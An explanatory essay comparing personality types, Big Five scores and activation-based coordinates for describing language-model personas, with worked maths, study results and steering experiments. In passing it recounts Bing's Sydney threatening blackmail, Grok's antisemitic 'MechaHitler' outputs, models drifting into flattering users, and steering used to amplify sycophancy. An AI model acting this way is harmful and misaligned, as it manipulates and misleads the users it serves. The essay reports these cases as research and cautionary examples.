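# Describing language-model characters: continuous coordinates or personality types

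## Types, scores and coordinates

A large language model writes text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Because it learns from an enormous body of human writing, it also learns to write in the manner of many different people. The character it shows in its output is its persona. This may be the helpful assistant that most chatbot users meet by default, or one that a user asked for, such as a pirate or a strict examiner. Some researchers describe personas with categories from human personality tests, such as "INTJ" or "highly extraverted". Others give each persona a position in a space, much as a map gives a town a latitude and a longitude.

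Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, liken a newly trained language model to an author. To continue a story in which David secretly wants the job his former colleague Linda is applying for, the model must somehow represent what David wants. Further training then refines one character, which they call the Assistant, and that character's traits explain much of what a chatbot does. Beckmann and Butlin (2026), in *Where is the Mind?*, reserve the word persona for "stable, reidentifiable dispositional profiles", which excludes roles that a model plays without settling into a recognisable character. A wider sense that includes these roles is more useful for description, because nobody knows whether a character is stable before measuring it a few times.

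One reason to describe personas is to compare models. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, compared the default personas of three openly available models with 240 traits. Gemma came out close to "calm" and "methodical", Qwen to "pensive" and "educational", and Llama to "patient" and "diplomatic". A developer who wants to give a model a particular character also needs a way to specify it. Characters can also change unintentionally. Anthropic's *Persona vectors* (2025) cites two cases: Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which in 2023 took on an alter ego named Sydney that declared love for users and threatened blackmail, and xAI's Grok, which for a brief period sometimes identified as "MechaHitler" and made antisemitic comments. It is harder to notice when a model slowly starts to flatter its users, and detecting that change requires a precise description of its character.

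### Two tests made for people

The Myers-Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI) sorts people into 16 types. Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Myers based it on the theory of the Swiss psychiatrist Carl Jung, and the first version dates from 1943. Its questions concern four either-or preferences: Extraversion or Introversion, Sensing or Intuition (how someone takes in information), Thinking or Feeling (how someone decides), and Judging or Perceiving (roughly, whether someone likes things settled or open). Each type combines one option from each pair and is written as four letters, such as INTJ, where N stands for Intuition.

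A common complaint about the MBTI is that most people fall somewhere between extravert and introvert. The test's publisher, The Myers-Briggs Company, replies that the MBTI sorts people and does not measure them. It compares this to handedness, since nearly everyone uses both hands but prefers one. Kerwin (2016), in *Clarifying Clarity*, applies the same reasoning to the number that accompanies each letter on some MBTI reports. The number shows how consistently a person chose one side, and so how likely the letter is to be right, but not how introverted the person is. The sorting is not especially stable. By the publisher's figures, 65 percent of people who retook the test within four weeks kept all four letters.

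MBTI appeals to language-model researchers largely because it is convenient. *Do Personality-Tuned LLMs Make Better Social Agents?* (2026) acknowledges the criticism of its reliability and validity but uses it anyway, because four binary dimensions are easier to use and evaluate than five continuous ones. *When Personality Meets Quantization* (2026), a study of compressed models, uses a 60-question version and treats the result as one of 16 classes. In *Machine Mindset*, Cui, Lv and colleagues (2023) trained models to fit each type. For INFP, they first used example answers written in introverted, intuitive, feeling and perceiving styles, and then questions and answers in which the speaker describes being an INFP.

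The Big Five, the main alternative, are five traits: openness (curiosity, imagination), conscientiousness (being organised and thorough), extraversion (being talkative, energetic, assertive), agreeableness (sympathy, kindness) and neuroticism (being tense, moody, anxious). The initials spell OCEAN. Psychologists found these traits through factor analysis, a statistical procedure that identifies which characteristics vary together when people describe themselves and others. Talkative people are usually assertive too, so both characteristics count as extraversion, though some assertive people are quiet. Srivastava, in a guide for the University of Oregon, calls the Big Five "a coordinate system".

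The Big Five is already a set of continuous scores, and people who set the character of a language model often use it that way. *Scaling Personality Control in LLMs with Big Five Scaler Prompts* (2025) writes an intensity for each trait into the model's instructions, and *FATE-5* (2026) also aims at continuous control of the five traits. Advocates of coordinates object when a researcher then cuts the score at a threshold and keeps only a label. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* (2026), which tests how well a model can infer people's personalities from interviews, makes such a cut on a scale from 1 to 40, with 21 separating low from high. People who score 19 and 23 for extraversion get opposite labels, while people who score 23 and 40 get the same one.

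Psychologists objected to sorting people into discrete groups long before language models existed. Soni, Schwartz and colleagues (2023) draw on that literature in *Large Human Language Models*. They argue that such groups often rest on arbitrary boundaries and that a person can belong to several groups in varying degrees, which they call "soft membership". Their argument is about the people whose writing a model learns from. It applies to personas only if personas also vary by degrees, which requires separate evidence.

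### Vectors, embeddings, activations and principal components

To see how coordinates work, suppose someone asks a model to play four characters and counts the exclamation marks and emotion words in every hundred words of output.

| Persona | Exclamation marks | Emotion words | Position on first component | Position on second component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Teenager | 6 | 6 | +2.8 | 0 |
| Accountant | 2 | 2 | −2.8 | 0 |
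| Sports commentator | 5 | 3 | 0 | +1.4 |
| Poet | 3 | 5 | 0 | −1.4 |

Each pair of counts is a vector, an ordered list of numbers. One can draw it on graph paper as a point, or as an arrow from the origin to that point. The numbers are the persona's coordinates, and the paper is a two-dimensional persona space.

The personas can also be plotted on axes other than the two counts. The average persona is at (4, 4), and the four points vary most along the diagonal through that average, where both counts rise together. This diagonal is the first principal component. The second principal component is the axis at right angles to the first that captures the most remaining variation, and in two dimensions there is only one axis to choose from. A persona's position on the first component is the sum of its two differences from the average, divided by √2. The teenager is 2 above the average on both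 counts, so its position is (2 + 2)/√2 ≈ 2.8. The second component uses the first difference minus the second instead of their sum, which puts the teenager at 0. The four squared positions sum to 16 on the first component and 4 on the second, so the first accounts for 80 percent of the variation.

A researcher could drop the second component, store one number per persona, and still keep four fifths of the variation. The commentator and the poet would then have the same score, although any reader could tell them apart.

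Real persona spaces start from hundreds or thousands of numbers, which usually come from embeddings or activations. An embedding is a vector computed from a piece of text so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. (The word also refers to the vectors that a language model assigns to words or pieces of words in its first step.) Activations are the numbers a model computes internally while it reads or writes. As Beckmann and Butlin explain, the model updates a long vector for each word or piece of a word, layer after layer, and certain directions in the space of these vectors correspond to features of the text. The further the vector extends in a direction, the more salient the feature. Anyone who has the text can compute an embedding of it, but getting activations requires access to the model itself, which the companies behind the leading commercial models do not give to outsiders.

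### One persona, described three ways

One invented persona is an archivist of old sea voyages who is exact and dry, patient with beginners, hard to rattle, and happiest alone with the ships' logs.

As a type, the archivist is an ISTJ. A reader can look up what that stands for, count how many of a developer's characters share it, and check whether a model told to play an ISTJ came out as one. The type is less useful for judging how similar two characters are. All ISTJs count as the same, however different their manner, and a reader can compare different types only by counting the letters that differ. *What a One-Hour Interview Does Not Tell an LLM About You* grades wrong guesses this way, as off by one letter or by two.

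On Big Five scales from 1 to 40, the archivist might score 27 for openness, 36 for conscientiousness, 12 for extraversion, 24 for agreeableness and 9 for neuroticism. These scores let a reader compare two archivists trait by trait or ask for one whose extraversion is 18, and most people would roughly understand that request.

The third description uses axes derived from data. Lu and colleagues had models play 275 roles, averaged the activations for each role, and calculated the principal components of those averages. In Gemma, the first component runs from roles such as bohemian and trickster to engineer and analyst, the second from chef and bartender to theorist and perfectionist, and the third from archaeologist and collector to teacher and tutor. With zero as the average role, the archivist might sit at (+0.6, +1.1, −1.6), which would put it a little closer than average to the analysts,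 make it fairly systematic, and place it well over towards the solitary scholars. A reader can see which familiar roles are nearby and notice if the archivist starts to drift back towards the default assistant.

Five trait scores are also the coordinates of a point in five-dimensional space. They differ from the third description in where their axes come from. The Big Five came from the way people, mostly in America and Western Europe, describe one another. The axes in *The Assistant Axis* came from differences in a model's own activations, and the first turned out to track how closely a role resembles the Assistant, which there is no reason to measure in humans. The drawback is that these coordinates apply to only one model. Gemma's third component has almost nothing in common with Qwen's or Llama's, so the archivist's −1.6 means nothing in those models.

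### The claim for coordinates

In *Noise-Driven Persona Formation in Reflexive Neural Language Generation* (2025), Shigemura, an independent researcher in Japan, proposes representing a persona as a "continuous position" in a three-dimensional space instead of as an MBTI type or a category derived from Big Five traits. The axes are Silence–Chaos, Logic–Emotion and Loneliness–Resonance, and their values come from features of the text that a model writes.

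Shigemura claims that coordinates have three advantages over labels. First, the distance between characters shows how similar they are. On the graph paper above, the accountant is 3.2 units from the poet and 5.7 from the teenager, whereas two labels can only match or differ. Second, coordinates show change as a trajectory. If the accountant moves from (2, 2) to (3, 3) and then to (5, 5) during a conversation, the movement is visible even if all three positions would get the same label. Third, a few dimensions are easy to compute and monitor. An observer can follow and plot three numbers in real time, whereas the embedding that Shigemura starts from has 768.

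The first two advantages come from using numbers of any kind. Big Five scores have them too, as long as they aren't converted into labels, and five numbers are hardly more trouble to track than three. The argument against labels is therefore much stronger than the argument for any particular coordinate space.

Coordinates do not rule out types. Shigemura sorts the same personas into three groups, named Observer, Resonator and Constructor, and plots each group as a cluster in the space, so a type might just be a name for a region. If personas gather in clumps with little between them, the MBTI publisher's handedness defence would have some force for language models, and a type would be a fair summary of where a persona sits. If they spread out evenly, whoever defines the types has to choose where to draw the borders.

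### Two objections

One objection is that the axes may lack a clear meaning. Principal component analysis finds a direction but doesn't name it. The diagonal in the example could be expressiveness, informality or youth, and the four personas fit all of these about equally well. Lu and colleagues named their axes by looking at which roles sat at each end, and in all three models they put a question mark after the proposed name for the third component. Shigemura worries that spaces with more than three dimensions are hard to interpret and gives a five-dimensional Big Five space as the example. This is an odd choice, because the names of those five traits are among the best known in psychology. Choosing the axes in advance, as Shigemura does, guarantees that each one has a name, but someone still has to show that the formula for Loneliness–Resonance, which draws on second-person pronouns and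 rhetorical questions, measures anything like loneliness.

The other objection is that a small sample invites overfitting, which means fitting chance features of the sample so that the result fails on new cases. If the example included a fifth persona, an auctioneer with nine exclamation marks and one emotion word, the first component would change from a rising diagonal to a line that slopes gently down. That one character would reverse the relationship the axis seemed to show, so that emotion words become rarer as exclamation marks increase.

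Shigemura gives this risk as a further reason to stop at three dimensions, because the space is based on only 246 documents. The useful sample is even smaller, since 47 of those are configuration files that no persona wrote. Using fewer axes reduces the risk, but the auctioneer example shows that it remains even with two. Adding more texts doesn't help much if they come from the same few characters. A hundred pages by one poet will show how steady that poet is, but not how poets differ from accountants.

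## Labelling a model with a personality test

To label a language model, researchers usually start with a questionnaire written for people. The model answers each item, and the researchers add the answers up into scores, divide each score at a threshold and report a type such as ENTJ or a label such as "high extraversion". Dividing the scores this way discards information. The procedure also assumes that a model's answers about its character describe how it behaves, and several recent experiments provide evidence against this assumption.

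### From answers to letters

Pan and Zeng (2023), in *Do LLMs Possess a Personality?*, gave six models a 93-item version of the MBTI. Each item offers two options, such as often speaking or acting quickly without thinking versus often acting on reason. A language model computes a probability for every possible next word or piece of a word, so Pan and Zeng took whichever of "A" and "B" was more probable where the answer would appear. Each answer adds one point to one of the eight preferences, and the preference with more points in each pair supplies the letter. Four of the models scored as follows.

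| Scale | ChatGPT | GPT-4 | Bloom 7B | BaiChuan 13B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extraversion–Introversion | 12–9 | 5–10 | 8–13 | 9–12 |
| Sensing–Intuition | 6–21 | 9–16 | 14–12 | 12–15 |
| Thinking–Feeling | 15–8 | 15–7 | 13–11 | 11–12 |
| Judging–Perceiving | 12–10 | 14–4 | 12–10 | 11–11 |
| Resulting type | ENTJ | INTJ | ISTJ | INFP |

GPT-4 has fewer points than the other models because Pan and Zeng left out the items it refused to answer. BaiChuan 13B split its judging and perceiving answers evenly and still received a P. Pan and Zeng also settle ties in favour of N, F or P in their other tables. By that rule, a single different answer would have made ChatGPT an ENTP.

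Pan and Zeng then tried to change the models' types. They told Bloom that it was outgoing, inventive and spontaneous, and its type changed from ISTJ to INTP. Half the letters changed, but the scores moved by only one answer on Sensing–Intuition and two on Judging–Perceiving, and the introversion score stayed the same. Further training on Chinese Wikipedia also changed the type to INTP, by shifting one answer on each of three scales. ChatGPT, which OpenAI had trained to follow instructions, changed far more. A role description cut its extraverted answers from 12 to 1 and changed its type to INFP. Pan and Zeng recommend the MBTI only as a rough indicator, and their scores support this.

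Newer models often come out as ENFJ, a type that people associate with warmth and guidance. In *When Personality Meets Quantization*, four of six models received that type by default and the other two were ENTJs. The paper suggests that this result comes from the training that turns a model into a helpful assistant. If so, the type describes something the models have in common and is little use for telling them apart. Results also vary with the test. *A critical analysis of MBTI-based personality profiling with large language models* (Tshimula, Galekwa and Chikhaoui, 2026) describes a test that used a different questionnaire based on Jung's theory. ChatGPT-3.5 was mostly an ENTJ, Claude 3 Opus an INTJ, and Gemini Advanced and Grok were INFJs.

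Small technical changes can alter a model's type too. Quantization shrinks a model by storing its numbers less precisely. One quantization method changed Mistral 7B from ENFJ to ENTJ and Qwen2.5 14B from ENTJ to ENFJ. The same experiments also prompted models to play each of the 16 types. Llama 3.1 8B tested as the requested type for 7 of the 16, while the two largest models, when uncompressed, still tested as ENFJ whatever the request.

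### What the cut costs

A cut at 50 gives scores of 51 and 99 the same label but scores of 49 and 51 opposite ones. If scores follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), it is easy to calculate how much this weakens correlations. Let X be the score in standard deviations from the average, let Y be something the score helps to predict, such as how much a persona talks, and let ρ be the correlation between them. A cut at the median replaces X with +1 or −1. The correlation between this label and Y is then ρ times the average distance of X from zero, which is √(2/π), or about 0.80, so a correlation of 0.50 falls to 0.40.

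The share of variation that a score explains is the square of its correlation, so the label explains only 2/π, or 64 percent, as much variation as the score. If the researcher also splits Y at its median, the correlation falls to (2/π) × arcsin(ρ), which is 0.33 in the same example. Splitting the score one standard deviation from its average, instead of at the median, multiplies the correlation by 0.66 rather than 0.80. Language models' scores tend to cluster at the agreeable, conscientious end of scales designed for people, so a cut at the scale's midpoint may be far from the models' average.

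Work on human writing offers some direct evidence that sorting people into types loses useful information. MBTIBench, a dataset that Tshimula and colleagues review, replaces each letter of a Myers-Briggs type with a probability. Systems that used these probabilities outperformed systems that used the 16 types in tasks such as predicting indicators of mental health.

Cutting scores into types also means that small measurement errors can change a person's type. Suppose people take the same test twice, and their two scores have correlation r, known as the retest reliability. If the scores are normal and cut at the median, the chance of keeping a letter is 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π, with the angle in radians. This is because the two scores can be treated as readings of one random point along two directions in a plane, separated by an angle whose cosine is r. The readings have opposite signs only if the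 point lies in one of two wedges of that angle, which together fill arccos(r)/π of the circle. Subtracting this fraction from 1 gives the formula. If the four letters vary independently, the chance of keeping all of them is the single-letter chance raised to the fourth power.

| Retest reliability | Chance of keeping one letter | Chance of keeping all four |
|---|---|---|
| 0.60 | 70% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 40% |
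| 0.90 | 86% | 54% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 65% |

A reliability of 0.80 is respectable for a questionnaire, yet most people would get a different type the second time. Most of the changes would be among people who scored near the cut. Someone who first scored a tenth of a standard deviation above the median would keep the same letter 55 percent of the time, compared with 98 percent for someone 1.5 standard deviations above it. Printing a number beside each letter, as some MBTI reports do, is useful because it preserves this difference.

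Human retest data are similar to those in the table. Tshimula and colleagues cite figures showing that 47 percent of people received the same four letters after five weeks, and that individual letters stayed the same for between 61 and 78 percent. If the letters changed independently, even 78 percent per letter would leave only 37 percent of people with the same type, so either the letters tend to change together or the figures come from different groups. The test publisher's more favourable figure, 65 percent within four weeks, would require a reliability of about 0.95. Over twelve months, the underlying scales have an average retest correlation of about 0.60, at which the formula predicts that only a quarter of people keep their type.

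### Stability under rewording and reordering

A continuous score avoids the cutoff between types, but it is still based on the same answers, which can change with details of the questionnaire unrelated to personality.

Tosato, Helbling and colleagues tested this in *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements*, using openly available models with 1 billion to 685 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. The models rated statements from 1 to 5 on two questionnaires, a Big Five questionnaire with 44 statements and another with 27 statements on Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. To remove randomness in how the models chose answers, the researchers set them to always choose the most likely one, and then shuffled the statements into 250 orders. Larger models' ratings varied less, but even models with more than 400 billion parameters had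 standard deviations above 0.3 points for individual statements.

The figure of 0.3 overstates how much a trait score moves, because the score averages about nine statements and some of the errors cancel. If the errors were independent, 0.3 would shrink to about 0.1. They probably aren't, since the model answers each statement with its previous answers still in the conversation. Shuffling has an effect only when that history is present.

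Plausible remedies for unstable answers did not reliably help. Tosato and colleagues rewrote the test statements to suit a language model, changing "Is depressed, blue" to "Focuses on negative aspects", for example, and found no significant change in stability. Letting models write out their reasoning before answering made the answers more variable, apparently because a model gave different justifications on different runs. In the largest models, paraphrasing the statements added to the variation caused by reordering them.

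Smaller tests have found similar problems. *A Comparative Study of Large Language Models and Human Personality Traits* (2025) used reworded MBTI and Big Five scales. The larger models scored much as they had on the originals, but the smaller models' scores changed noticeably. Until the researchers changed the instructions, Llama 3.1 8B chose option C on a scale that offered only A and B. *Personality testing of large language models* compared seven models at two points in time. According to Tshimula and colleagues' summary, Llama 3 and GPT-4o were reasonably consistent, while GPT-4 and Gemini changed substantially. *FATE-5* also points out that common questionnaires may appear in models' training data.

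The most favourable evidence comes from Serapio-García, Safdari and colleagues (2023), in *Personality Traits in Large Language Models*, later published in Nature Machine Intelligence as *A psychometric framework for evaluating and shaping personality traits*. They gave 18 models two Big Five questionnaires, one with 300 items and one with 44. They presented each item separately so that earlier answers could not influence later ones. They also varied the prompt around the items, using 50 short biographies (one persona likes to remodel homes), five ways of introducing the statement and five ways of listing the possible answers, for a total of 1,250 combinations.

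One thing they measured was whether answers about the same trait agree with one another. The usual statistic is Cronbach's alpha:

α = k/(k − 1) × (1 − sum of item variances / variance of the total score)

Here k is the number of items. Alpha is 0 if the items vary independently and 1 if they rise and fall together exactly. For PaLM 62B, which was not trained to follow instructions, alpha ranged from −0.55 to 0.67 across the traits. For Flan-PaLM 62B, a version that was, the reliability statistics averaged in the mid to high 0.90s. Scores on the two questionnaires had an average correlation of 0.90 for GPT-4o and for the largest Flan-PaLM, but roughly zero for Llama 2 models without instruction training.

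These results are compatible with the instability that Tosato and colleagues found. Alpha measures whether answers vary together, which can happen because of something other than the trait. If a new introduction raises every extraversion answer by half a point, alpha stays high even though the trait score has changed. Asking items in isolation also removes the order effect. So a large, instruction-trained model can give coherent answers for each persona, but a researcher who changes the layout of the test may still get a different score for the same persona.

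### Answers and behaviour

Serapio-García and colleagues also compared the trait scores with 11 other tests, on subjects such as aggression, values and creativity, and found correlations like those in people, especially in instruction-trained models. But those tests were also questionnaires, so the correlations show that a model's answers to one questionnaire are consistent with its answers to others.

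Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025), in *The Personality Illusion*, compared models' questionnaire answers with their choices in tasks. They gave 12 instruction-trained models the Big Five questionnaire and another on self-regulation, followed by tasks adapted from psychology. In a card game, a model was told that good cards earned points and bad ones lost them, then decided how many of 32 cards to turn over. Another task looked for social bias in how a model paired names with good and bad words. To test honesty, the researchers compared a model's stated confidence with its accuracy and checked whether its confidence stayed the same when it reviewed its answer. To measure sycophancy, they asked for a view on a moral dilemma, then asked again after adding a user's contrary opinion.

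Only about 24 percent of the links between a trait and a task were statistically significant. Of those, 52 percent were in the direction expected from research on people, compared with 50 percent expected by chance. One model, Qwen3 235B, did clearly better than chance, at 82 percent.

The same experiment tested persona prompts, with a similar result. Han and colleagues instructed models to be agreeable, then used a regression to test which measurements predicted whether the instruction was present. Agreeableness scores on the questionnaire predicted it strongly, with a coefficient of 3.95, while the coefficient for sycophancy was 0.03, indistinguishable from zero. More agreeable people tend to give way more readily, but in these models the instruction changed questionnaire answers and had little effect on choices.

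One possible defence is that broad traits predict single acts poorly even in people, where the correlation rarely exceeds 0.20. Kocielnik, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs*, examined this point with 11 models and four tasks. Alongside the Big Five, they used questions about specific intentions. For example, they asked whether the model intended to flip cards carefully in a particular game, rather than whether it was cautious in general.

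The Big Five did no better than before. Of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, 3 were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and 2 of those 3 were in the wrong direction. Each combination had only about 54 observations, so a correlation had to reach roughly 0.27 to be significant, and the test would often have missed an effect as large as those seen in humans. Pooling the models mostly solves this problem. On the card, sycophancy and honesty tasks, even the best trait then had a correlation of only 0.06 or 0.07, with a margin of error that included zero.

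The specific questions worked much better, with an average correlation of 0.40 on those three tasks, which is within the human range. Much of this correlation depended on putting the questions and the task in the same conversation. When Kocielnik and colleagues separated them, the correlation for honesty fell only from 0.67 to 0.53, but for sycophancy it fell from 0.47 to about zero. Apparently the earlier answers had influenced the later behaviour. Assigning the models 30 different characters made their answers more repeatable, but it did not restore the link with behaviour in any model that had lost it.

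Another defence is that the Big Five is the wrong vocabulary because it wasn't designed for software. In *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, Contreras (2026) wrote 300 items about things language models do, such as adding unrequested disclaimers or refusing harmless requests. He gave them to 25 models 30 times each and found five traits: responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The trait scales were highly internally consistent, with alpha at 0.93 or higher. He then collected 2,500 responses to ordinary requests and had 151 people rate 300 of them.

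The average correlation between a model's questionnaire scores and the human ratings was 0.09. With only 25 models, the estimate for any single trait is imprecise, but the result for guardedness is hard to dismiss. The human ratings were most reliable on that trait, so the models clearly differed in how cautious they were, yet the correlation was −0.14. Verbosity had the highest correlation, 0.40, but its questionnaire scores barely predicted how many words a model wrote. The wording of the items mattered here too, since direct statements and short scenarios about the same tendency ranked the models in unrelated orders.

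These three experiments used only continuous scores, so the gap between answers and behaviour does not favour coordinates over types. Replacing "INTJ" with four or five questionnaire scores restores the information lost when scores are cut into types, but it does not close that gap. A better remedy is to score what a model writes or does, or to measure its activations.

The personality type assigned to a model from its text can depend on the situation in which the model is writing. Tshimula and colleagues describe an experiment in which a separate model assigned MBTI types to social media messages. It classified the tested model as ENTJ when that model wrote original posts and as INTP when it commented on other people's. Human writers were consistent across posts and comments.

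### Types as instructions

Labels are much more useful for telling a model what to do. Four letters fit in any prompt, many users know what they stand for, and a model could have learned about the types from the many descriptions online. Besta, Chandran and colleagues (2025), in *Psychologically Enhanced AI Agents*, tried prompts as short as "Respond from an ISFP perspective." Their fullest alternative, which never names the type, takes seven paragraphs to describe how an ESTJ communicates, leads, solves problems and so on.

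Besta and colleagues first used a 60-item online test to check whether the prompts had worked. GPT-4o mini's scores separated clearly on three of the four scales and less clearly on Sensing–Intuition. This is weak evidence that the prompts worked, because the prompt for the test included four sample answers that matched the requested type. In one, an introvert rejected large impromptu get-togethers as overwhelming. A model that can copy a pattern would do well on such a test without changing in any other way.

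The behavioural results are more interesting. In each round of the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, two players choose whether to cooperate or defect. A player scores highest by defecting against a cooperator, but both score higher if both cooperate than if both defect. GPT-4o defected in about 90 percent of rounds in the role of a Thinking type and about 50 percent in the role of a Feeling type. Feeling types also changed strategy about twice as often. The players exchanged non-binding messages before each round, and introverts kept their word 54 percent of the time, compared with 33 percent for extraverts.

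In another test, Qwen3 235B wrote stories from 100 prompts, and a language model graded them. When assigned a Feeling type, Qwen3 wrote more emotional and personal stories with happier endings. Some other improvements had little to do with personality. The stories were more cohesive than human ones even when Qwen3 had no assigned type or the prompt only called it an expert.

Han and colleagues, by contrast, found that persona prompts barely affected behaviour. The difference may lie in how directly the prompt relates to the task. Besta and colleagues' detailed description of an ESTJ mentions decisions based on logic and objective criteria, and choosing the better payoff follows easily from that. A list of words for an agreeable person includes no instruction to abandon a position on a moral dilemma. Serapio-García and colleagues also found that prompted traits showed up in social media posts,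 where the task is to write in character. Type prompts therefore seem to work best when the behaviour is close to something in the description, and a developer who needs a particular behaviour should test for it directly.

Prompts can also specify the degree of a trait. Serapio-García and colleagues combined 104 adjectives with qualifiers such as "a bit", "very" and "extremely" to request nine levels of each Big Five trait. In 11 of the 12 models they tested, the requested level and the resulting score had an average rank correlation of at least 0.80. The check was again a questionnaire, and a model told that it is extremely talkative will almost certainly agree with "I see myself as someone who is talkative". Still, a developer can use this method to request a slightly reserved character, which no MBTI type allows.

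The game results compare types one letter at a time, such as all Thinking types with all Feeling types, or all introverts with all extraverts. They do not show that a full type such as INTJ has any effect beyond those of its four letters. Besta and colleagues also treat the letters separately in their mathematics, where they rewrite the MBTI as four pairs of numbers between 0 and 1. The two numbers in each pair, such as Extraversion and Introversion, add up to 1, so four numbers are enough to fix a position. An ENTP is any persona with more than 0.5 on Extraversion, Intuition, Thinking and Perceiving.

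The paper describes each pair of traits both as a probability distribution and as a degree of alignment with a trait, which are different claims. An Extraversion value of 0.7 could mean that a persona is moderately extraverted or that it is 70 percent likely to be an extravert. The MBTI's publisher would accept only the second reading, but for a language model the first is closer to what the prompts and games deal with.

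On that reading, the 16 types are regions of a four-dimensional persona space, with boundaries at 0.5. A persona that scores 0.51 on Introversion, Intuition, Thinking and Judging is an INTJ. If all four scores drop to 0.49, it has moved a distance of only 0.04 but becomes an ESFP, the opposite type on every letter. If they rise to 0.99 instead, it moves 0.96 and is still an INTJ. Such cases would be rare if few personas fell near the boundaries, which depends on whether personas form separate clusters.

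## Building coordinates from a model's activations or weights

Researchers who have their own copy of a model can measure its character without a questionnaire. They can record its activations while it writes in character, or train it to behave differently and see how its weights change. The weights are the model's learned parameters and stay fixed during a conversation, while the activations change with every word.

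Measuring a model's activations or weights produces thousands or millions of numbers, which researchers have to reduce to a few axes. One approach starts from a trait, such as extraversion, and finds the direction that goes with it. The other starts from a large collection of personas and calculates the directions in which they differ most.

### A direction for a chosen trait

*Persona Vectors* (Chen et al., 2025) sets out the usual method for finding a direction for a chosen trait. *PERSONA* (Feng, Zhao et al., 2026) uses it to find ten directions, one for each end of each Big Five trait.

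To find the direction for "outgoing", they give a capable language model a short description of the trait. That model writes five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions placed before a conversation. One prompt in each pair asks for outgoing answers and the other for the opposite. It also writes 40 questions likely to bring out the trait and a guide for scoring answers from 0 to 100. The model under study then answers half of the questions with each kind of prompt, and the researchers average its activations over the words of each response. The persona vector is a difference between two averages:

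v = average activations of outgoing responses − average activations of reserved responses

Both sets of responses answer the same questions, so the subject matter largely cancels out, but any other consistent difference remains. For example, if the outgoing responses are also longer, the vector partly measures length.

Suppose a model had only two activations, which average (5, 4) in outgoing responses and (1, 1) in reserved ones. The persona vector is the difference between these averages, (4, 3), and its length is 5. We can score a new response with activations (3, 4) by multiplying the matching numbers, adding the products and dividing by the length, which gives (3 × 4 + 4 × 3)/5 = 4.8. The average reserved response scores 1.4 and the average outgoing one 6.4, so the new response is about two thirds of the way from reserved to outgoing.

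Researchers can also use the vector v to change the persona, which is called steering. While the model writes, they replace its activations h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. Steering is a useful check because a direction that merely accompanies outgoing text might not affect what the model writes. Feng and colleagues steered Qwen2.5 7B and had another language model score the results from 0 to 100. Four of their ten directions gave these scores.

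| Direction | α = −1 | α = 0 | α = 1 | α = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outgoing | 23.2 | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 |
| Nervous | 6.6 | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 |
| Dependable | 68.9 | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 |
| Self-interested | 4.8 | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 |

The outgoing and nervous directions clearly work, but equal steps along them do not produce equal changes in behaviour. The last step on the nervous direction raises the score eight times as much as the first. Feng and colleagues also measured steered personas with a Big Five questionnaire, rewritten as everyday scenarios, and found correlations above 0.9 between α and most trait scores. Correlations can be that high even when the changes are quite uneven. For example, the four nervous scores in the table have a correlation of 0.95 with α.

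The other two rows show the method's limits. Qwen is so dependable by default that steering can only make it less dependable. It also barely becomes self-interested at any steering strength, which Feng and colleagues attribute to safety training.

*What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (Zeng, Emami and Choi, 2026) found the same pattern with 53 traits in two openly available models, Qwen3 8B and gpt-oss-20b. All nine traits concerned with carrying out tasks, such as resourcefulness and curiosity, were already strong by default in both models, and steering at full strength added an average of only 3.8 points in Qwen3 and 2.4 in gpt-oss. Steering had the largest effect on traits that the defaults exclude, such as exaggeration and sycophancy. gpt-oss refused to write the examples for "evil", which left nothing to average into a vector. Zeng and colleagues instead took the vector from a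 fine-tuned (further trained) version of the model and applied it to the original. Failing to extract a vector from a model's own examples therefore doesn't prove that the model has no such direction.

A persona vector measures a trait as one set of prompts defines it, at one layer of one model, so the result also depends on the choice of layer and on which model writes the contrasting prompts. Feng and colleagues tried five layers of Qwen2.5 and got an average trait score of 71.4 at layer 20, compared with 50.5 to 56.9 at the others. The "careless" direction scored 84.4 at layer 20 but below 18 at the other layers. When a small Qwen model wrote the prompts instead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the vectors' score on PersonalityBench fell from 9.60 to 8.93.

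### Adding traits together

If each trait has its own direction, a researcher should be able to build a persona by adding several directions in chosen amounts, which Feng and colleagues call vector algebra. On PersonalityBench, which has about 90 situational questions per trait, their steered Llama 3 8B averaged 9.60, and a version fine-tuned for each personality averaged 9.61. The score adds the results for the two ends of a trait, each out of 5, so both methods are close to the maximum of 10 and the test can hardly distinguish them. A prompt describing the trait scored only slightly lower, at 9.43.

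Steering lets a researcher adjust each trait by degrees and change the mixture between replies. Feng and colleagues tested this with 100 dialogues of eight scenes each. In one, the owner of a food truck must answer a friendly invitation while overwhelmed by work. Before each reply, the model chose an adjustment between −2 and +2 for each Big Five trait, and the corresponding vectors steered it as it wrote. A judge preferred Qwen's steered replies to its ordinary ones 83.4 percent of the time.

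They also tried coarser adjustments, which comes close to comparing coordinates with labels directly. The steered replies won 82.1 percent of the time with nine levels per trait, 80.5 percent with five, and 75.2 percent with only three (−1, 0 and +1). Three levels amount to "less", "same" and "more", so degrees do seem to matter. But the three-level version also left out the strongest adjustments, which may account for some of the drop, and nine levels did nearly as well as a continuous scale.

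Adding traits is simplest when their directions are perpendicular, because changing one trait then doesn't change the readings on the others. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for two vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones. Feng and colleagues describe their directions as approximately orthogonal (close to perpendicular), but several of their cosine similarities are far from 0.

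| Pair of directions | Cosine similarity | Angle |
|---|---|---|
| Calm and dependable | +0.751 | 41° |
| Outgoing and careless | +0.635 | 51° |
| Nervous and careless | +0.601 | 53° |
| Calm and careless | −0.714 | 136° |

In a space with 3,000 dimensions, two random directions usually have a cosine within about 0.04 of zero. These pairs overlap heavily even though they come from different Big Five traits. Feng and colleagues think the overlaps reflect associations in the training text, where calm people tend to be reliable and outgoing people a little careless.

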